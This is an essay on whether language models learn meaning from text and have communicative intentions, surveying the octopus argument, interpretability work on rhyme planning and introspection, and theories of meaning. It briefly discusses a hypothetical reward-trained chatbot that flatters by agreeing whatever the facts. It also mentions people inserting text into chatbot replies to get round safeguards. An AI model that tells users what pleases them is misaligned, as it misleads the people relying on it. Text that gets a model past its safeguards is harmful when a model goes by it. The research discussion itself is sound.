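This was already false when they presented the paper in July 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, had come out in May. GPT-3 at that point had been trained only to predict strings, but with a few worked examples in its prompt it correctly answered every two-digit addition in OpenAI's test and about 80% of the three-digit ones. Memorised answers cannot explain this, because OpenAI searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems and found only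 17.

Bender and Koller chose arithmetic as a task that requires a system to interpret language in an external world, "the world of arithmetic". If they were right about the task, GPT-3 had learnt such an interpretation from text. A defender of their argument could say that adding numbers correctly does not show that a model knows what "three" refers to. But if the task can be done without interpreting language in this way, GPT-2's failure at it was not evidence for their argument.

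Bender and Koller's claims about the octopus are harder to judge, partly because people misremember them. In Weil's retelling, the octopus fails to tell A to get coconuts and rope and build a catapult to fight off the bear. In the original, A invents the catapult herself, and the bear comes later, when she has only sticks. Near the end of the paper, Bender and Koller write that a network's internal representations are "insufficient to e.g. correctly build a coconut catapult". Gyges treats this as a prediction that a language model could not explain how to build one, and responds that some models trained only on text can. Read literally, the sentence is about building a catapult, which no program can do without controlling a machine.

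The passage about the bear does imply a prediction about text, because A needs only advice. Bender and Koller also tried her plea on GPT-2. One continuation was advice to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store, and another was a promise that her heart would stop and she would feel no fear. GPT-3 was better but still unreliable about everyday physical situations. Marcus and Davis published the results of 157 tests from August 2020 in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*. In one, a thirsty person pours a little grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued the story with the person's death.

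By early 2023 this had changed. Gyges cites an experiment in which Microsoft researchers asked an early version of GPT-4 how to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail. It proposed laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three and resting the laptop on top, so that its flat surface could support the bottle and the nail. The researchers understood that this version had learnt only from text, but OpenAI has published little about its training, so the example is weaker evidence about pure string prediction than GPT-3's sums.

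Chatbots in 2026 have been trained on much more than text, so their ability to give A sensible advice does not test the prediction.

### Training on images, code and success at tasks

Bender and Koller write that "meaning can conceivably be learned" if the training data include grounding in something outside language, such as photographs or records of conversations marked with whether the speakers succeeded. They also say their argument does not apply to a system that is further trained on reading-comprehension questions, because the answers show how pieces of text relate in meaning. They describe the unit tests in Java code as "partial grounding".

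Gyges argues that developers have since met these conditions repeatedly. Every leading model since GPT-4 has trained on images as well as text. In reinforcement learning, the part of post-training that rewards success, models learn from running code, proof checkers, exam questions and people's judgements of their answers. If defenders of the 2020 argument limit it to string prediction, it therefore no longer covers the systems people use, and if they apply it to those systems, they go beyond its premises.

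This is Gyges's best objection, although it counts more against how people use the argument than against the paper. Gyges's complaint that Bender and Koller wrote as if text-only models were the entire frontier is less fair, since they discuss work on combining text with images and call it exciting. The new kinds of training also don't all supply the same thing.

| Training signal | What it connects words to | What it leaves out |
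|---|---|---|
| Captioned images | How things look | How heavy they are, or what people do with them |
| Running code | What a program does | Why somebody wanted the program |
| Proof checkers | Whether each step follows | Why the theorem matters |
| People's ratings | How a reader reacts to an answer | Whether the answer was true or merely pleasing |

Grounding is nearly complete for programs. If the meaning of a Java program is its function from inputs to outputs, then a model trained on the results of millions of runs has had access to both the code and its behaviour. Grounding is partial for pictures, but when a tenant sends a photograph of her boiler and asks what the flashing light means, a model trained on images can find the light. Bender and Koller said that a system that had learnt the meaning of a human language would be able to do this kind of task. Ratings of a model's answers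 come closest to communicative intent, because an answer that misses what the user wanted tends to score badly.

In *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions* (2026), Bender replies that such training yields understanding only in a thin sense. Her 2024 lecture, *What we can do with what we know about how language works*, suggests what a thicker sense would involve. It emphasised joint attention, in which a child and a carer attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is doing so. Toddlers pick up a new word from someone who shares their attention in this way, but not from a voice behind a screen. On this view, language consists of cues to what another person intends, and people learn to read those cues by working things out together, a kind of interaction that a file of captioned photographs does not contain.

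"Thin" is a fair description of some of what models have learnt. A model can link the word "cold" to pictures of frost and complaints about broken boilers without ever having felt cold. But Bender and Koller defined understanding as getting from an expression to the speaker's intent, and a system that can do this for requests, programs and photographs understands them by that definition, however it learnt to. Also requiring shared attention or felt experience makes the definition stricter than it was in 2020. Even a thin understanding contradicts the 2021 description of models as working without "any" reference to meaning, at least if that description covers today's chatbots.

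The evidence from child development also gives the argument limited support. Bender and Koller report that Dutch children who watched German television did not learn German, and conclude that machines should not be expected to learn meaning from form alone. But television shows pictures along with the speech, so it is not form alone. If the example proves anything about machines, it is that images are not enough either, which conflicts with the paper's suggestion that photographs could provide grounding. The example is more naturally read as describing how children learn. A child hears far fewer words than a language model processes in pretraining, and may need a carer's help to learn from so few.

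### Learning meaning and having an intent

Even if Bender and Koller's argument succeeded completely, it would not show that language models lack communicative intent. The argument concerns whether a system can recover other people's intents from their words, which is a separate question from whether the system has intents of its own. The octopus, for example, does not know what the words mean, but it has aims in sending its messages, because it is lonely and wants A to believe that she is talking to B. On Grice's analysis, though, a hidden aim like this is not yet a communicative intent. Sahlgren and Carlsson remark that an octopus that joins a conversation out of loneliness must already want to communicate, and that a language model, which produces output only when prompted, would have no such motive.

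Sahlgren and Carlsson also describe a simple chatbot that has an aim but little comprehension. It calls restaurants to book a table, following a script and sorting the replies into a few categories. In a limited sense, it acts on an intent and recognises the intents of the person who answers. If understanding were only a matter of grasping intents, this chatbot would understand language better than a model that can answer difficult questions about a long text, which they consider absurd.

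It is also possible to work out someone's intentions without having them, as a detective does with a suspect's plans. Training on images, code and ratings can make a system better at working out from a tenant's messages what she wants, but that does not show that the system intends to tell her anything when it answers.

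## Whether today's models have communicative intentions

Working out what a writer is trying to do makes text easier to predict, and a language model that does this could also use that information to choose its own next words. Andreas (2022) builds a limited case for intentions on this idea in *Language Models as Agent Models*. He claims that models sometimes represent the beliefs, desires and intentions of the likely author of the text so far, and that these representations influence what a model writes next, much as an author's intentions influence what the author writes.

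### Writing as the likely author

Andreas uses an imaginary encyclopedia to show how this could happen. Each article is a list of statements by one unnamed author. A third of the authors believe the statements in set A, a third believe those in set B, and the rest believe both sets, even where they contradict each other.

Suppose, for illustration, that each set has ten statements, with none in common, and that authors pick at random from what they believe. If an article opens with a statement from A, its author can't be a B believer. An A believer would pick that statement one time in ten, and someone who believes everything would pick it one time in twenty, so the odds are two to one that the author is an A believer. After five statements from A, the odds are 32 to one. A network that tracks these odds will predict the sixth statement better than one that tracks only how often each statement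 appears in the encyclopedia.

Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 such articles without any information about who wrote them. A simple classifier could identify the type of author 98% of the time from the network's internal state partway through an article. When he started the network in the average state for articles by A believers, it wrote statements from A 89% of the time.

He finds the same pattern in an experiment on real text. In 2017 Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without their star ratings. One number inside the network tracked whether the reviewer liked the product and predicted this correctly 92% of the time. Holding that number at its highest or lowest value made the network write favourable or unfavourable reviews.

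In both experiments the intention belongs to the hypothetical author of the text, not the model, and Andreas does not claim otherwise. He says that the encyclopedia network as a whole "clearly" has no communicative intent, because it doesn't express consistent beliefs from one article to the next. A human author also normally has a belief before starting a sentence that expresses it. But a model partway through a sentence about the best evidence for some claim about rutabagas might happen to draw the word "sentient", and it must then continue as somebody who believes that rutabagas are sentient.

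Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, reach a mixed conclusion for a related reason. They hold that beliefs, desires and intentions require internal representations of the world and stable dispositions to act on them. They find strong evidence for the representations. For example, other researchers trained a model only on lists of moves in the board game Othello, and could tell from its internal activity whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%. They find the evidence for the dispositions inconclusive. Models' behaviour in games suggests planning, but it is unclear whether their output is stable enough to be best explained by the pursuit of a goal. The encyclopedia network would fail this test, since it changes author with every article.

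A sceptic can still suspect that a model's apparent goals are an effect of memorisation. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) treat this as the default hypothesis. They compare models to Blockhead, Ned Block's imagined machine that answers every question by looking up a reply prepared in advance. They conclude that models do more than recite, and note that many empiricist philosophers have thought flexible blending of learned patterns could be the basis of rational decisions. If so, a system trained only to predict text could still form smaller goals while working on a particular prompt. To find such a goal, researchers have to examine the inside of the model before it writes the words the goal is supposed to explain.

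### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A model writing a rhyming couplet could look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end of the second line, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, patterns that each tend to go with one concept. They found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

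They then suppressed those two features and strengthened one for "green", taken from another poem. This changed the last word, but only when they did it at the line break. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) considers this the most telling part of the evidence, because it ties the choice of rhyme to a point several words before the rhyme appears. Across 25 other poems, strengthening the feature for a chosen word made the line end in that word 70% of the time. The earlier words in the line also changed. After a first line about the moon's gentle light, the model with "green" strengthened wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". The researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, so either their tool missed some or the model doesn't always plan.

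Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that planning requires a representation of a future word that both causes the model to write that word and shapes the words leading up to it. Researchers can't establish planning just by reading a future word from a model's internal activity, because a model that could only count in twos would be predictable many steps ahead without planning anything.

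One study tested five Qwen-3 models, the largest with 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" if the model is going to say "accountant". The largest model got "an" right more than 80% of the time, while the smallest two always chose "a". Suppressing the features for "accountant" made the models worse at choosing "an", and strengthening those features fivefold made them much better at it in cases where they had failed. The results were weaker for couplets, where the models often identified the rhyme ahead of time, but even the large ones seldom wrote the rest of the line to lead up to it.

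Other attempts to reproduce the finding also had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of rhyme planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) reports that information about the coming rhyme emerges at the line break as Qwen, Gemma and Llama models get larger. Jacopin found no sign of a plan at the line break in four open models with at most 2.6 billion parameters. When Jacopin strengthened a rhyme word's feature at the line break, that word became the first word of the new line in 703 of 720 samples, but the rhyme did not change. Jacopin then replaced the model's whole internal state at the line break with the state from a nearly identical poem that had a different rhyme. This changed the rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement.

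Jacopin reads these results as showing a limit of the original finding, which seems right. The models were tiny, and the tools for finding features were much coarser than Anthropic's. It is harder to explain why *What's the plan?* found planning in models as small as some of Jacopin's, though the two studies measured different things. The evidence that models plan rhymes is good for one commercial model and patchy for small open ones. The leading models of 2026 are far more capable than any of these.

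Rhyme planning meets the weakest condition for communicative intent, that words serve a goal. It also looks like the kind of commitment that some philosophers require, since settling on "rabbit" restricts what can come before it. The plan is the model's own in the sense that it concerns the words the model is about to write. A sceptic could say that the model is only predicting what an imagined poet would write, and the experiments can't exclude that, but the representation selects the words either way. Rhyme planning falls short of communicative intent mainly because a poet who picks "rabbit" for its sound has not yet tried to tell anyone anything, and the experiments involve no reader whose beliefs the line is supposed to change.

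### Checking whether a word was intended

Grice's account requires speakers to represent their own intentions in some way. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested something close to this in Anthropic's models. He showed a model a sentence, asked what word came to mind, and filled in the model's answer himself with an unrelated word, such as "bread". He then asked whether the model had meant to say that word or whether it was an accident. Models usually answered that it was an accident.

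That answer alone proves little, because a model could reread the conversation and notice that "bread" doesn't fit. So Lindsey repeated the test, but added the pattern of internal activity that goes with "bread" while the model was processing the original sentence. Claude Opus 4.1 was then less likely to call the word an accident, and it sometimes made up a reason why bread had come to mind. The text of the conversation hadn't changed, so the new answer must have depended on the altered internal state.

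Lindsey ran this experiment on 50 pairs of sentences and words, with two controls. Adding the pattern for a different word did not have the same effect, and neither did adding the pattern for "bread" after the forced word instead of before it. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, and several other Claude models showed it weakly.

This is evidence about the model's own state, which is unusual among experiments on intention. It bears on only a thin kind of self-representation, since the model seems to check whether it was inclined to say a certain word. An inclination to say "bread" is much less than an intention that someone should believe something. Lindsey says that the mechanism may be shallow and specialised, and that failures of introspection remain the norm. There is also a practical reason for a model to have this ability. People insert text into a chatbot's replies to get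 round its safeguards, and Anthropic trains its models to resist this, so the models have been under pressure to tell their own answers from inserted ones.

In another test from the same paper, Lindsey told the model that he might inject a "thought" and asked whether it noticed one. At the best settings, Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injected concept and named it correctly about 20% of the time. Lederman and Mahowald's *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reproduced the detection in large open models, but found that a model could often detect that something unusual had happened without being able to identify it. In those cases, the model tended to make up an answer.

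If introspection in models generally works like this, it doesn't meet Grice's requirement, because a speaker has to represent what the intention is, not merely that something is happening. Part of this objection doesn't apply to the forced-word test, since only the matching concept changed the model's answer. But the results don't conflict, because checking whether two words match is easier than naming one of them.

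Post-training appears to affect self-monitoring a great deal. In Lindsey's tests, models that had only been pretrained reported injected thoughts about as often when there were none as when there were some. Macar, Yang and colleagues found in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that detection was strongest when a post-trained model was acting as an assistant. So the 2021 description of language models may have been right about self-monitoring in GPT-3 but wrong about it in later chatbots.

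### Working out what the other person wants

A speaker also needs some idea of the audience. Kwon tested whether models detect what a sender wants. Every test message ended in the same words, for instance "Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now." An earlier sentence showed that the sender either was proud and wanted recognition or wanted blunt criticism. Kwon trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it replied, then tested the classifier on phrasings that were not in its training data. The classifier identified what the sender wanted every time in all six models. A classifier trained only on which words the message contained did no better than chance.

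The models also inferred wishes that the sender never stated, such as wanting appreciation for a birdhouse meant as a birthday present for someone's mother, but scrutiny for one meant for a portfolio. The classifier told such cases apart 87% to 95% of the time, though their wording provided more clues than in the earlier ones.

Yet the replies often ignored the intention the model had inferred. When the user wanted recognition, one small Qwen model respected that wish only 65% of the time and otherwise offered unrequested feedback. The figure rose to 98% when Kwon strengthened a pattern of activity closely tied to the user's wish. Three of the six models had this problem. Because the intention is the user's, these experiments are evidence only about how a language model represents its audience. They also complicate Andreas's argument, since a model can represent an intention that doesn't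 guide its reply. Researchers who find an intention represented inside a model still have to show that it affects what the model writes.

Conversation is harder to interpret than a single message because what people imply can change from one sentence to the next. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tested models on this with 271 examples. In one, Bo offers to help and Aya replies that Cai was looking for someone to buy drinks, which implies that Bo could do it. Aya then adds that it must be done by now, which cancels the implication. The strongest models, such as GPT-5.4, matched people on some kinds of implication, including the step from "some" to "not all". On examples from real conversations, models struggled to do better than chance. They also often got an implication right even when the researchers had removed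 the context or the remark that carried it, which suggests that they were partly guessing from what is usually true. This is a weakness on Clark's view of conversation, in which speakers keep track of what they and their partner have established.

### Moore's paradox

The philosopher G. E. Moore pointed out that nobody can sensibly say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", even though both halves could be true. People who assert something present themselves as believing it, so the second half contradicts what the first half conveyed. The sentence stops being odd if the speaker is only reading the first half aloud. It is therefore a good test of whether a model takes account of what the speaker is doing as well as what the words mean.

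Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, gave such sentences to 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and recent versions of Qwen and Gemma. When pooled, the models ranked Moore's sentences between ordinary sentences and outright contradictions, as people do. Rewording the sentences made little difference. The researchers then described a pupil, Robin, who has to read out a worksheet that says "The side gate is closed" and add a comment of her own. The table shows the average change in how often models accepted a sentence when Robin was reading aloud instead of making a statement.

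| What Robin says | Change with reasoning on (percentage points) | Change with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that. | +53 | +40 |
| The side gate is closed, but that's okay. | +6 | +15 |
| It's my turn, but I don't believe that. | −4 | +10 |

The third sentence, "It's my turn," is the important control. It is not on the worksheet, so Robin is asserting it even though she is doing a reading exercise. Models mostly still rejected it, which shows that they responded to what Robin was doing and not just to a mention of reading aloud.

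Zheng and colleagues then asked how the models arrive at these judgements. One standard theory treats a listener as working backwards from a speaker. Write S(u | s) for the probability that a speaker in situation s would say u, and P(s) for how likely the situation was to begin with. The listener's probability for the situation is then

L(s | u) ∝ P(s) × S(u | s).

If a speaker would never say u in situation s, then S(u | s) is zero, and a listener who hears u should rule out s.

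The researchers asked each model separately what Robin would say in 12 situations and which situations she might be in after saying a given sentence. The two sets of answers often disagreed. In one kind of situation, Robin has good evidence that a high walkway is safe, but it looks dangerous to her and she believes it is unsafe. Most models predicted that she would call it unsafe and would not say Moore's sentence. But when given Moore's sentence and asked which situations Robin might be in, the same models included this one. Reasoning made the mismatch worse. With reasoning on, models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations that their own answers about what Robin would say should have excluded, depending on the model family. The written reasoning of some models, including the Qwen family and Haiku, mentioned Moore by name more than 89% of the time.

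Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learnt the paradox as a fact about sentences, "not as a requirement on speakers". That is a fair reading of the traces, though a model's written reasoning may not match the computation behind its answer. The result is not evidence that models don't assert anything themselves, because the questions are all about Robin. A philosophy student might also recognise the example and apply a remembered rule, and that student's own assertions would still be genuine.

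Mandelkern and Linzen's warning against setting models a standard that children would fail is especially relevant here. A two-year-old who asks for juice could not explain why Moore's sentence is odd, and would do badly on many of the implications that Spinoso-Di Piano and colleagues tested. A model could likewise fail such tests and still have simple communicative intentions, but this doesn't show that it has them. People credit the child with an intention because she wants the juice, keeps asking until she gets it and then stops, and a model needs to show something comparable.

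### The argument from reward training

Stone and Stojnić doubt that post-training could give a model communicative intentions. Their main objection is that post-training rewards replies for suiting a conversation, while a communicative intention has a particular content, such as getting a tenant to believe that an engineer will visit on Tuesday. Nothing guarantees that the reward model, the program that scores the replies, will consistently score replies that convey one proposition higher than replies that convey another.

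Stone and Stojnić illustrate this with a flatterer. Suppose the tenant asks, "Is it Tuesday or Wednesday? I think it's Tuesday." A system rewarded only for agreeable words might answer "Yes, it's Tuesday" if that is correct and "Yes, it's Wednesday" if it isn't. It includes "yes" because raters like the word, whatever it means in context. Stone and Stojnić add that a reward model reflects the combined preferences of paid raters, so its scores do not measure what this tenant believes. They also ask what Grice's further requirement, that the tenant recognise the speaker's intention, would mean as a constraint on a reward model.

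The argument shows that training for reward does not guarantee communicative intentions, but not that it can't produce them, because a system's aims can differ from what the process that produced it selects for. Natural selection favoured people for leaving more descendants, not for meeting Grice's conditions, yet people do intend to tell each other things. In the rhyme experiments, the model formed a plan for one particular word, although its training did not specify any plan. Stone and Stojnić also write as if the reward model still guided a chatbot's choices during a conversation, but it is usually used only in training, where it helps shape the parameters that produce the chatbot's words. Only examining the model can settle whether those parameters now support intentions.

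Kwon's results answer another part of the objection, since models do represent what the particular person in the conversation wants. The results on implied meaning, however, support the objection. The Gricean part of the objection also accurately describes the evidence, because none of these experiments found a model representing that a reader will believe something because she recognises that the model wants her to. The studies show goal-directed choice of words in one model, self-monitoring in others, and a grasp of other people's wishes in still others, but they do not show all of these producing a single reply.

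Reto Gubelmann objected on different grounds in 2024. He argues that using language is acting, that acting requires intentions, and that only autonomous organisms can have them. A language model, in his view, is a mechanism that serves purposes set from outside, though he thinks this could change as models develop. If only organisms can have intentions, then results about rhymes or injected thoughts are irrelevant, and models can't have communicative intentions until machines maintain themselves as organisms do. That requirement seems too strong for an account of communication, since none of Grice's conditions concerns how the speaker stays alive. The more plausible part of the objection is that a model's goals are set from outside, which becomes important for agents.

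### Chatbots as role players

The AI researcher Murray Shanahan accepts that people will go on describing chatbots in terms of beliefs and intentions, and proposes a way to do so without being misled. In 2023, he and his colleagues described a chatbot as playing a role. On this view, the character may intend to inform the user, as a character in a play does, while the underlying network has no such intention. Andreas's network fits this description well, since it can write as an A believer without being one. Lindsey similarly describes the assistant as a character whose words the model produces.

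Shanahan's best illustration is the game of twenty questions. A person playing it picks an object and then answers questions about it, but a chatbot may say it has picked an object when it hasn't. At the end it names an object that fits all its answers, and if the user regenerates that reply, it may name a different one. The character the chatbot is playing has had an object in mind all along, but nothing in the system corresponds to that thought. The network maintains a range of possible characters, each with a different object in mind.

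This is a serious problem for anyone who takes a chatbot's apparent intentions at face value. If nothing in the system determines what the character has in mind, nothing determines what it means. But this can vary from case to case, and researchers can test it. In the couplet, the model had chosen a small set of rhymes before it started the line, and changing the representation of the rhyme changed the line. In the twenty-questions case, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers can fix the object by writing "a teapot" at the start. As long as that note stays in the model's context, every later answer can depend on it, and regenerating the last reply should give the same object.

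The role-play view also fits some models better than others. A model that has only been pretrained can take on almost any character, and a few words in the prompt may change which one. After post-training, the default character's habits are the network's normal behaviour. Actors have aims apart from their parts, but it is unclear what the corresponding aims of a chatbot's network would be. If the network does nothing except play the assistant, and the assistant's goals reliably control what it does, there is less reason to say that the goals belong only to a role. But a change of prompt can still bring out a different character, so the comparison with acting still partly holds.

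### What long-running agents change

The experiments on intention described so far examined single replies or very short exchanges. By 2026 many models also work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps and receive the results of their actions. Suppose the tenant asks an agent to get her heating repaired. It emails an engineer, who replies that he can come on Thursday to look at the cooker. The agent writes back that the problem is the boiler, explains that the flat has no heating, and asks for an earlier date. Once the engineer confirms that he will come on Tuesday for the boiler, the agent stops writing to him and tells the tenant.

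This behaviour has much of what the rhyme lacked. The messages serve a goal outside the text. They are supposed to change what one person believes and does, and the agent adjusts them when he misunderstands. They also work largely as Grice describes, since the engineer comes because he recognises that someone is asking him to. A system could send such messages without representing any of this, but that explanation becomes less plausible as the exchange gets longer and less familiar. Such agents also have the sort of stability that Goldstein and Levinstein were looking for, because the same goal explains many different actions.

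Stone and Stojnić disagree, arguing that added instructions, retrieved documents, reasoning steps and agentic processing make intentions harder to attribute. In their view, these additions constrain the model's choices without making it any better at recognising what the user needs, and make the basis of those choices less transparent. They are right about the transparency. But one of their requirements was that an intention should close off other options, and a written plan can do that. An agent that has noted "engineer booked for Tuesday" need not reconsider Wednesday at every step. A plan meets the requirement only if it has this effect, which researchers can check by editing the plan and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes.

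The goal still came from the tenant, which may be decisive for anyone who requires a speaker to have goals of its own. But that requirement is odd if applied strictly, because a letting agent's assistant who writes the same emails also gets the task from someone else, and nobody doubts that she means what she writes. She may care about her job or feel sorry for the tenant, while an AI agent may have no such feelings. That would affect why each pursues the goal, but not obviously whether each is asking the engineer to come. Andreas makes a modest version of this point when he says that a model can have beliefs and goals in the sense that a robot's planning system has them.

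The case for communicative intentions is therefore considerably stronger for an agent in the middle of a task than for a chatbot giving a one-line answer, and it is weakest for a model that has only been pretrained. This case still rests on behaviour. To find internal evidence for it, researchers could look for one representation of what the engineer currently believes and another of what the agent is trying to get him to believe, and then alter each in turn. If the agent intends to inform the engineer, changing the first representation so that he already knows about the boiler should stop the explanation, even though the task and the earlier emails are unchanged. If the agent is only continuing a plausible correspondence, it should still give the explanation.

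## Whether text can mean something that no one meant

Even if researchers concluded from such tests that agents and chatbots never intend to tell anyone anything, the systems' sentences might still mean something. Stone and Stojnić consider a user who asks Claude for the capital of Spain and gets the answer "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Most people would readily call that answer true. But a sentence can be true only if it means something, and the 2021 passage seems to rule out any meaning in Claude's answer.

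Stone and Stojnić set out the difficulty as three claims that can't all be true:

1. What chatbots write is meaningful.
2. What a chatbot writes is meaningful only if the chatbot has communicative intentions.
3. Chatbots have no communicative intentions.

These three claims cannot all be true. "Meaningful" here means that the sentence has a meaning, whether or not Claude means anything by it. If it referred to speaker meaning, the second claim would follow from Grice's analysis and there would be no puzzle, since nobody would expect a system without intentions to mean anything by its words.

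### Denying that the words mean anything

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for giving up the first claim. They start with ambiguous words. In their example, Sita sees a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window, mistakes it for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see what it is, so they take her to be talking about the equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that Sita said something false. If so, her intention helped determine what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available.

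Many sentences leave something open in this way. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses and either could own them. If Malik is five and measures 130 cm, "Malik is quite tall" is true compared with other five-year-olds but false compared with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the argument to all words, since the same string of letters could belong to infinitely many possible languages and mean something different in each. They think only the producer's intentions and beliefs can determine which conventions apply, so even "Madrid is the capital of Spain" means nothing unless whoever produced it was in some sense using English.

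The intention can be implicit rather than a conscious plan. Sita has one concept for the animal and another for the equipment, and if the first leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal. Even a child can meet this standard. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models fail it because they encode "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. They add that a model learns only to predict tokens, so any implicit intentions it had would be to predict tokens.

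The point about encoding holds only at the network's input. Millière and Buckner (2026) explain in *The Philosophy of Language Models* that a model starts with a generic representation of each token and refines it, layer by layer, to fit the context. In Stone and Stojnić's example, training pushes the representation of "racket" one way when words like "tennis" and "serve" are nearby, and another way near "din" and "banging". The point about prediction is an instance of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, inferring from a model's training in prediction that it only predicts. If an implicit intention is just an internal representation that explains the choice of a word, researchers can look for one, and the "rabbit" feature that shaped Claude's couplet is a candidate.

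Hattiangadi and Schoubye could respond with another of their points, that a model's internal numbers could stand for anything, since the same kind of network can process protein sequences or brain scans. But the firing of Sita's neurons, taken by itself, could also stand for anything. If her contact with actual bats makes the difference, the argument becomes the older one about whether a system can learn meaning from text.

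Hattiangadi and Schoubye also have to explain how people learn things from chatbots. They answer that readers supply an "ersatz" meaning. If an ant left a trail that looked like Sita's sentence, she would automatically read it as English, in effect pretending that a competent speaker had written it. Suppose a user asks whether any mammals can fly, and a chatbot answers that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about which kind of bat the answer concerns. The user settles on the animal because that reading fits her question and is more likely to teach her something. On their view, a user who settled on the sports equipment would be choosing badly but, strictly speaking, would not be misunderstanding the answer.

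This is hard to accept. If a translator put the answer into Spanish using "bate" (the sports equipment) instead of "murciélago" (the animal), she would have made a mistake, whatever she hoped to learn from it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could call it a mistake within the pretence, just as it is a mistake to say that Hamlet is the prince of Norway. But if English vocabulary and the user's question lead every competent reader to the same pretended meaning, it is unclear how that meaning differs from conventional meaning.

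### Giving the chatbot a mind

In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) reject the third claim. They hold that ChatGPT is a complete linguistic and cognitive agent, so its sentences are meaningful for the same reason that a person's are. They start from everyday observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France, and treat these as data that a theory of mind and language should fit. If a theory designed for humans can't accommodate these observations, they would rather change the theory.

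Cappelen and Dever make their case partly by answering reasons for doubt. They reject the step from "it predicts text" to "it just predicts text". Michael Jordan is a basketball player, but he isn't just a basketball player, and a hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton but also worth a hundred dollars. They say nobody has shown that text prediction fully explains everything ChatGPT does, and that assuming it does begs the question. They also object to treating odd mistakes as evidence that there is no mind, since small children make things up, give irrelevant answers and wander off mid-conversation, yet nobody doubts that they have minds.

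These are good replies to bad arguments for the third claim, but they don't show that it is false. The hundred-dollar bill is more than cloth because people accept it as payment, and ChatGPT would need some comparable fact that gives it intentions. Stone and Stojnić complain that Cappelen and Dever never explain what ChatGPT's communicative intentions would consist of, or where exactly Grice went wrong. Cappelen and Dever also deny that examining a model's internal mechanisms can help discover its mental states, so they have to rely mostly on observations of its behaviour.

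Both solutions make the truth of "Madrid is the capital of Spain" depend on Claude's psychology. But a user can check the answer in an atlas without knowing whether Claude was trying to inform her. If researchers later proved that Claude had no intentions, nobody would withdraw the judgment that its answer was true.

### Meaning borrowed from the training text

A chatbot's text might need an intention behind it to mean something, but that intention could be someone else's. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, look for it in the people who wrote the training text. They develop the psychologist Alison Gopnik's idea that a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people have written. Copies take their meaning from an original. If a page falls out of a biography of Shakespeare into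 a faulty photocopier, the copies still refer to Shakespeare, even though nobody meant to make them.

Most of a chatbot's sentences are not copied from human writing, so Lederman and Mahowald need to explain how a new sentence can borrow meaning. They first consider a program that draws single words at random from human writing. Each "Shakespeare" it prints refers to the poet, but if it happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the result would be a fluke and not really a sentence. A second program takes a human sentence and swaps the names at random. It might produce "Barack Obama was born in 1564", which must be meaningful because it is false. It has meaning because the program kept the structure of the original sentence. Lederman and Mahowald think language models preserve something similar. The models' output is intelligible because their training text was, and a model trained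 on gibberish would write gibberish.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to whether text is intelligible. They imagine a community whose language has the same grammar and statistical patterns as English but very different meanings. A model trained on that community's writing would end up with the same parameters and give the same answers. This objection seems to prove too much, because a photocopier would also make identical copies of identical pages in the two communities, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that photocopies are meaningful. Each copy would mean what the original page meant in its own community. A model's sentences could likewise take their meaning from the community whose text trained it.

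The view that a model's words borrow their reference from its training text is harder to defend when the model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was involved in the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and died in the Thermidorian Reaction, the overthrow of the Committee's leaders. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but presumably nobody had ever called him that, so the name's reference can't have come from the training text.

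Lederman and Mahowald consider four other groups of people whose intentions might explain the reference, and find a problem with each:

- The people who rated answers in post-training: a model without that training could probably do the task too.
- The developers: one team might build a model as a chatbot and another might build the same model to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the first model's text meant anything.
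- The user: a prompt put together at random could get the same reply.
- The reader: this is the most promising option, but a reader could understand marks made by the wind just as well.

They suggest that the simplest explanation may be that GPT-4 intended the name to stand for Robespierre. Interpretationism is the view that a system has beliefs and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Anyone who gives this view some credence should count the example as some evidence that GPT-4 has intentions.

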